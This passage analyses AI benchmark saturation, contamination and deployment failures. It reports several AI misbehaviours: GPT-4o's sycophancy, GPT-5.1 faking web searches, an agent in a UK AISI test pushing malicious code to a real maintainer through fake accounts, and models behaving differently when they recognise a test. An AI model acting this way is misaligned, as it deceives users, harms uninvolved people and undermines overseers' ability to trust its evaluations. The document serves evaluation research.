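Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, which ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance might produce on a test of that size. If the two models score *s*₁ and *s*₅ (as fractions) on *n* items, the standard error of the gap is approximately

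SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

and the index is

exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%. The standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20], or about 0.095. The 0.04 gap between them is about 0.42 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.42²), or about 0.84, which is high.

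A statistician would normally divide by the number of items (400), not its square root (20). Akhtar and colleagues used the square root as an "effective size" because the full number would have made the standard errors of a few enormous benchmarks tiny. They also tried using the full number and ignoring size altogether. The choice makes a big difference to the example.

| Effective size of a 400-item benchmark | Index | Label |
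|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 (square root, the usual setting) | 0.84 | High |
| 400 (full number of items) | 0.03 | Low |

With the full number of items, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label. Their ranking by saturation changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of how many are saturated.

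With the usual setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The true trend may be stronger, because the researchers included only benchmarks with reasonably up-to-date results. Developers may have stopped running some old benchmarks because they were saturated.

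Akhtar and colleagues analysed several properties together and found that age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 items and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41.

Private benchmarks, whose items the public cannot see, were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. This may well be right, since a model can get better at a task without seeing the test. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so if two of them were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

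The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still outscore the current ones. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. A high index is therefore evidence that a benchmark no longer separates the best models, but not that those models have mastered the task.

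### Failures behind a high score

A saturated benchmark can still work as a regression suite, which is why Anthropic "graduates" tests with high pass rates. It is much less useful for finding out what is still wrong with a model. In the invented example for the selection formula, 8 of the benchmark's 56 items were interactive. A model that passes all 48 self-contained items but fails half of the interactive ones scores 52 out of 56, or 93%. Five such models would get the same high score even if each failed in different conversations. No score on those 56 items is evidence about the 32 interactive findings that the builder left out.

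Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for groups of items, which would reveal the 50% failure rate in this example. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, because it creates "false confidence that a capability question is resolved".

### Mastery, practice and leaked items

Suppose a model scores 98% on a benchmark of conversations like the one about the work retreat. It may have mastered the task, in which case it will keep to any limit a user sets. Or its developers may have trained it on thousands of similar conversations, so it has learned to add up prices before giving a final list but might still overlook a guest's nut allergy. Or the retreat conversation itself may have been in its training data, and the model learned what to say at turn nine.

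Evaluators can try to tell these apart by giving the model other tests.

| Reason for the high score | Score on new items in the same format | Score on a different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | High | High |
| Practice with the format | High | Lower |
| Memorised items | Lower | Lower |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a common complaint that AI companies train for benchmarks to advertise high scores. To resist this, Chollet and colleagues use hidden puzzles for official scores on their own benchmarks, a series of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the puzzles to the company's servers, so hiding them completely is difficult. Chollet and colleagues therefore call one set "semi-private", because it could leak, and keep a separate private set for the final scores in their competition.

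### How researchers detect contamination

The simplest way to find contamination is to search the training data for the exact words of test items, but most leading companies do not publish that data. Another way is to write new items and see whether models score lower on them. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets.

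Word matching misses reworded copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data is public. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found the training texts closest to each test item. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item.

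They found at least one such copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the training data, although the Olmo team had reported scores on it. The team has since fixed this.

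The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for beginners. A model could learn this without anyone copying the benchmark, arguably as part of learning to program.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those items and by about as much on the other half, whether the copies were exact or reworded. It did not rise on a separate test built on detective stories, but this is weak evidence that the gains were specific to MuSR, because Olmo 3 had been close to guessing on that test from the start. When the researchers added reworded copies at a rate of only 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen items still rose by 10–11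 points. The experiment shows how much contamination can raise a score, but it does not show how much Olmo 3's score had already been raised, because the researchers' search had found no natural copies of MuSR.

The rise on unseen items is a problem for the method used with GSM1k, which compares scores on a benchmark with scores on new items. This comparison can expose a model that has memorised particular answers. But if training on reworded copies of benchmark items also raises scores on new items in the same format, a contaminated model can pass the check and appear only to have practised the format. Evaluators then also need a different test of the same ability.

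### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is an example of how contamination and faulty grading can combine. The model sees a description of each software fault, but not the tests that decide whether its repair works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

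At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests called a function named "get_annotation" that was not in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, a model that solved every one of them but none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, only three points more than the best model at the time. A model that has memorized the original repair can score higher, because that repair includes what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the description did not.

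To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI in effect used exploratory testing. GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach based on their replies. In cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. The audit establishes that contamination occurred, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised the scores.

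OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only about 70% were sound, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. It could do so partly because some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

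Many of the faults in both benchmarks arose when people's work was converted into test tasks. OpenAI points out that people wrote the bug reports and fixes while working with one another, often through long discussions, and that the results do not always make sense as isolated tasks. Leaving out the discussion, unlike restating the work retreat as one prompt, could make these coding tasks harder or even nearly impossible, because the description no longer contained everything the tests required.

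### FrontierMath Tier 4

Contamination is a much less convincing explanation for the rise in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 6% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the new model, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

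The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Errors in the problems may therefore have caused some early failures. But even if all 19 had been impossible, the best model at launch would have solved only about 10% of the other 31.

A more serious concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to some of the problems and their solutions. In the first version, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. This is the opposite of what contamination would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra failed at most one problem, so it must have solved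 nearly all the problems OpenAI had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whose developer had no such access, each scored 87.8%.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models found valid solutions to two problems by numerical shortcuts that the problems' author had not intended. But GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. No training data could have contained that result, so new mathematical ability is the natural explanation for most of the rise.

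The benchmark still separates models, although OpenAI describes it as saturated. The five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 73.2% and 97.6%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.18, or "low". The benchmark has almost no room left to measure a future model's improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but it can still show which of the other models are catching up.

### Whether interactive benchmarks age more slowly

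Interactive benchmarks may last longer because a simulated user's messages vary from run to run, so a model cannot memorise one correct conversation. However, the tasks and data behind the conversation are usually fixed, and developers can still train agents on the format with simulated users. GPT-5.5 already passes nearly all the telephone support tasks in the τ-bench family.

Akhtar and colleagues included several agent benchmarks, including one from that family, but did not test whether these saturated more slowly than the others, and no study has yet settled the question.

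At least one interactive benchmark has aged very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score depended heavily on how much the model could retain as it played. In the standard setup, it carried forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the other. Anyone who builds or runs an interactive benchmark must decide how a model may store earlier context, and that decision can affect the score more than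 the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3 may also be easier to master than a test that depends on how people react. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark's games have predictable mechanics and definite goals. A customer may misunderstand a question or change their mind, and how quickly models learned the games is little evidence of how quickly they will learn to handle such behavior.

### Replacing old items with new ones

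Benchmark builders can make memorisation less useful by regularly adding new items, but this does not prevent saturation. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99 despite regular updates. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that also adds new problems, had an index of 0.77. A model that can really do a kind of task will not fail because the examples are new, if they are of the same difficulty.

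A lower score on new items can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have encountered the old flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which the model scored 39.0%. Contamination may account for part of the difference, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Evaluators could compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to human experts who had seen neither.

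New items also make it harder to compare scores over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several changes made to the test even before its second version. In November 2025, Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem because newer models kept reaching the limit, but it reran only some recent, strong models. In January 2026, it found mistakes affecting two problems and adjusted some scores. Each change made the test fairer, but a graph of all the published scores would mix improvements in the models with changes to the test.

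Builders can reduce this problem by carrying some old items over into each new version, or by running the same models on both versions, as JBDistill did with its replacement set. But older models may no longer be available, and reused items can leak.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 maths problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Solutions cannot leak into training data while the problems remain unsolved. Once a solution is public, the problem is no longer a fair test for later models, so the benchmark will lose items as mathematicians and AI systems solve them.

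A regression suite needs its old items because a team can only tell whether the retreat assistant has started overspending again by rerunning something close to the original conversation. But if a developer fixed the fault by training on that conversation or reworded copies of it, the fix may not extend much further. To check, the team can keep the original and write a few new variations for each release, such as a wedding with a guest limit or a trip with a fixed return date. If the assistant passes the original but fails the variations, the fix was probably too narrow.

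## Failures in deployed systems that fixed tests missed

Developers often discover that their tests were too narrow only when a product fails in use. Some then publish accounts of what went wrong, which are valuable because they concern real systems rather than experiments. But these accounts can't be used to estimate how often fixed tests fail. A company has to explain a fault that millions of people have noticed, but it has little reason to write up the faults that its regression suite caught before release. None of the best-documented cases traces a finding from a tester's notes to a finished test item that then missed the fault, so none shows that turning exploratory findings into fixed tests caused the failure.

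### The sycophancy release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

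OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review. Offline tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good, as did a trial of the new model with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch an assistant that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

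Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good figures and released the update because the trial users seemed to like it.

In the user trial, real people had whatever conversations they wanted with the new model, so it was not a fixed test. But OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people often like flattery. The company had also started using the thumbs ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, and believes this probably made the sycophancy worse. The trial therefore relied partly on the same measure that had probably helped cause the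 fault. A single stored prompt in which a user proposes an obviously foolish investment might have been a better test, if the grader penalised empty praise.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching emotional reliance. This was mainly an omission, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests after the withdrawal. Accumulated context may have contributed, because the assistant's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it in general. The company also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial together caused the problem, as with Kaner's office telephone, where every function worked on its own.

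OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when trial figures look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. The testers' warning looks obvious in hindsight, but OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell how many good updates the new policy would have delayed.

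### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. ChatGPT would pass a test that sent only the first message, and it might also pass one that used a restated prompt, because the restatement would make the danger plain.

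OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. This is less reassuring if the figure counts single replies. At 95% reliability per reply, and if failures are independent, a conversation with twenty sensitive replies has about a 36% chance of containing no failure. A test that supplies a fixed history of careful answers could also miss mistakes that the model would have made in a live conversation.

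OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May 2026 meant to help the assistant notice risk that emerges gradually. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on difficult requests from real use and human red teams. It reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context and the user makes no explicit harmful request. The company's tests therefore now include at least some context-dependent failures.

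### Tests built from ordinary conversations

Difficult requests from real use are not a representative sample. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models, have included results on "Challenging Prompts", which it selected because earlier models failed on them. Jain and colleagues found that failures collected from one model often don't occur in another, so such prompts may also make a new model look better than it is.

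In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses ordinary conversations instead. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, with the old model's replies, and delete the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. If the chosen message were turn seven of the retreat conversation, the new model would answer the request for a cook and the test would end, two turns before the assistant failed to mention the overspending.

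The study's frozen history covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data, and software removed account details and other identifying information. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for sensitive subjects. The results therefore apply best to the conversations that remained.

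An automated audit first searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, which makes the method more open-ended than most benchmarks even though the conversations are fixed. A language model then grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same graders score the new model's real conversations so OpenAI can check its forecasts.

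In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes, while Challenging Prompts did so for 7, about as often as chance.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, partly because many rates had barely changed. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

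GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had no test for this, but the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and found that their audit would have caught the problem. For GPT-5.4, however, they predicted a rate of 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Errors that large came mostly from differences between the test setup and the real product, including how each generated replies, rather than from the borrowed histories. To measure the histories' effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, and then conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. This is almost exactly the comparison in the theoretical argument about stored histories. The two rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

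A factor of 2.5 could still matter to a release decision, and verdicts on individual conversations can change even when overall rates are stable. But the result is encouraging for regression suites because it compares successive models from one company, as a developer would. It is less informative about failures that take several turns to develop, since each test ends after one new reply. Adding more simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but three extra turns did help in the product tests in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, perhaps because the two studies measured different behaviour.

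Even a random sample of one million conversations will probably miss very rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, the sample has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

People outside OpenAI can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection used to build WildBench. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it misses many current uses of chatbots, but researchers could still use it to estimate roughly which failures would be common.

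### Agents that run for hours

An agent's failure may depend on hours of its own work, which makes it harder to reproduce from a stored conversation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. Some steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

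Before restoring limited access, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and let it act again with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. The replays were not exact, because the model could act differently each time and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation perfectly.

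This is one of the few published cases in which a company found interactive failures, turned them into tests and then reported how the model behaved in use. OpenAI says that improving the model's performance on these tests also led to safer behaviour after it restored access, but it made several other changes at the same time, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement. One fault was that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which tests of short tasks could hardly have caught.

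OpenAI can also test coding agents by continuing records of its employees' work. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate plausible results for the agent's commands, because a new agent soon issues different commands from those in the record, as Gonuguntla found, and replaying the stored results would not be enough. They gave the model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to online services. The conversation up to the user's last message is still fixed, but the environment responds to what the new agent does.

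To check how realistic these runs were, the researchers asked another model to pick the real run from a pair. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the extra information, at which point it could no longer tell them apart. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

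### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a fixed task with an obvious pass rule, but the agents also had access to the real internet. Staff found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

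A grader that only checked whether the agent had obtained the data would have missed all of this. UK AISI reports that staff reviewed all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic places on its generally available models were off.

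Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, turned the incident into a repeatable scenario. A long-running agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then let models continue from this fixed history for up to 50 turns, without internet access, while another model simulated the environment by inventing the results of their actions.

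The researchers edited the summary to test which information would have stopped the attack. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

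A benchmark could have asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable. The question would be self-contained, repeatable and easy to grade, and Mythos 5 would have passed in many of these situations. This is the clearest case of an agent acting differently from how it answers a simple test, because the model had the same information both times. Most of the other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they had said that this would cause harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

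The replay covered only one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity task and gave the agent a chance to attack someone unconnected with the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
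| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, so the original incident was not peculiar to one model or one run. But the scenarios were designed to provoke attacks, so 60% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary work. Equal scores also do not necessarily mean the same thing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if that had been easier. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more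 often if those runs had continued.

### When models recognise a test

The three newest Claude models in the table behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they keep to the limits people set for them. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer Claude models gave that answer much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models believed they were not being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts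 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The problem extends beyond this case. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and recommends reading the results alongside findings on test awareness.

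Suspecting a simulation can also have the opposite effect, because a model may attack targets more readily if it treats them as fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. Astra's score of 32% may therefore be too high to reflect its real-world behavior, while the newer Claude models' scores may be too low. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident for this reason.

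They nevertheless advise evaluators not to excuse a failure because the model said it was in a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said this about a real person, and its reasons were often poor. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files.

Tests made from real conversations are much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the model in the conversation had mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning.

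| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Model mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulation from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 1.20% |
| The coding benchmark SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

The first column measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it noticed during the task. Much of what gave the tests away was their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Conversion can therefore make a test recognisable, because tidying a messy conversation into a precise, self-contained task may remove the signs that a real person wrote it.

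Keeping the original conversation avoids this, but ordinary conversations rarely lead to situations as dangerous as the one in the UK AISI incident. Evaluators have to construct such situations, and the more capable models increasingly notice. UK AISI is working on more realistic simulations so it can compare models like GPT-6 Astra with the others.
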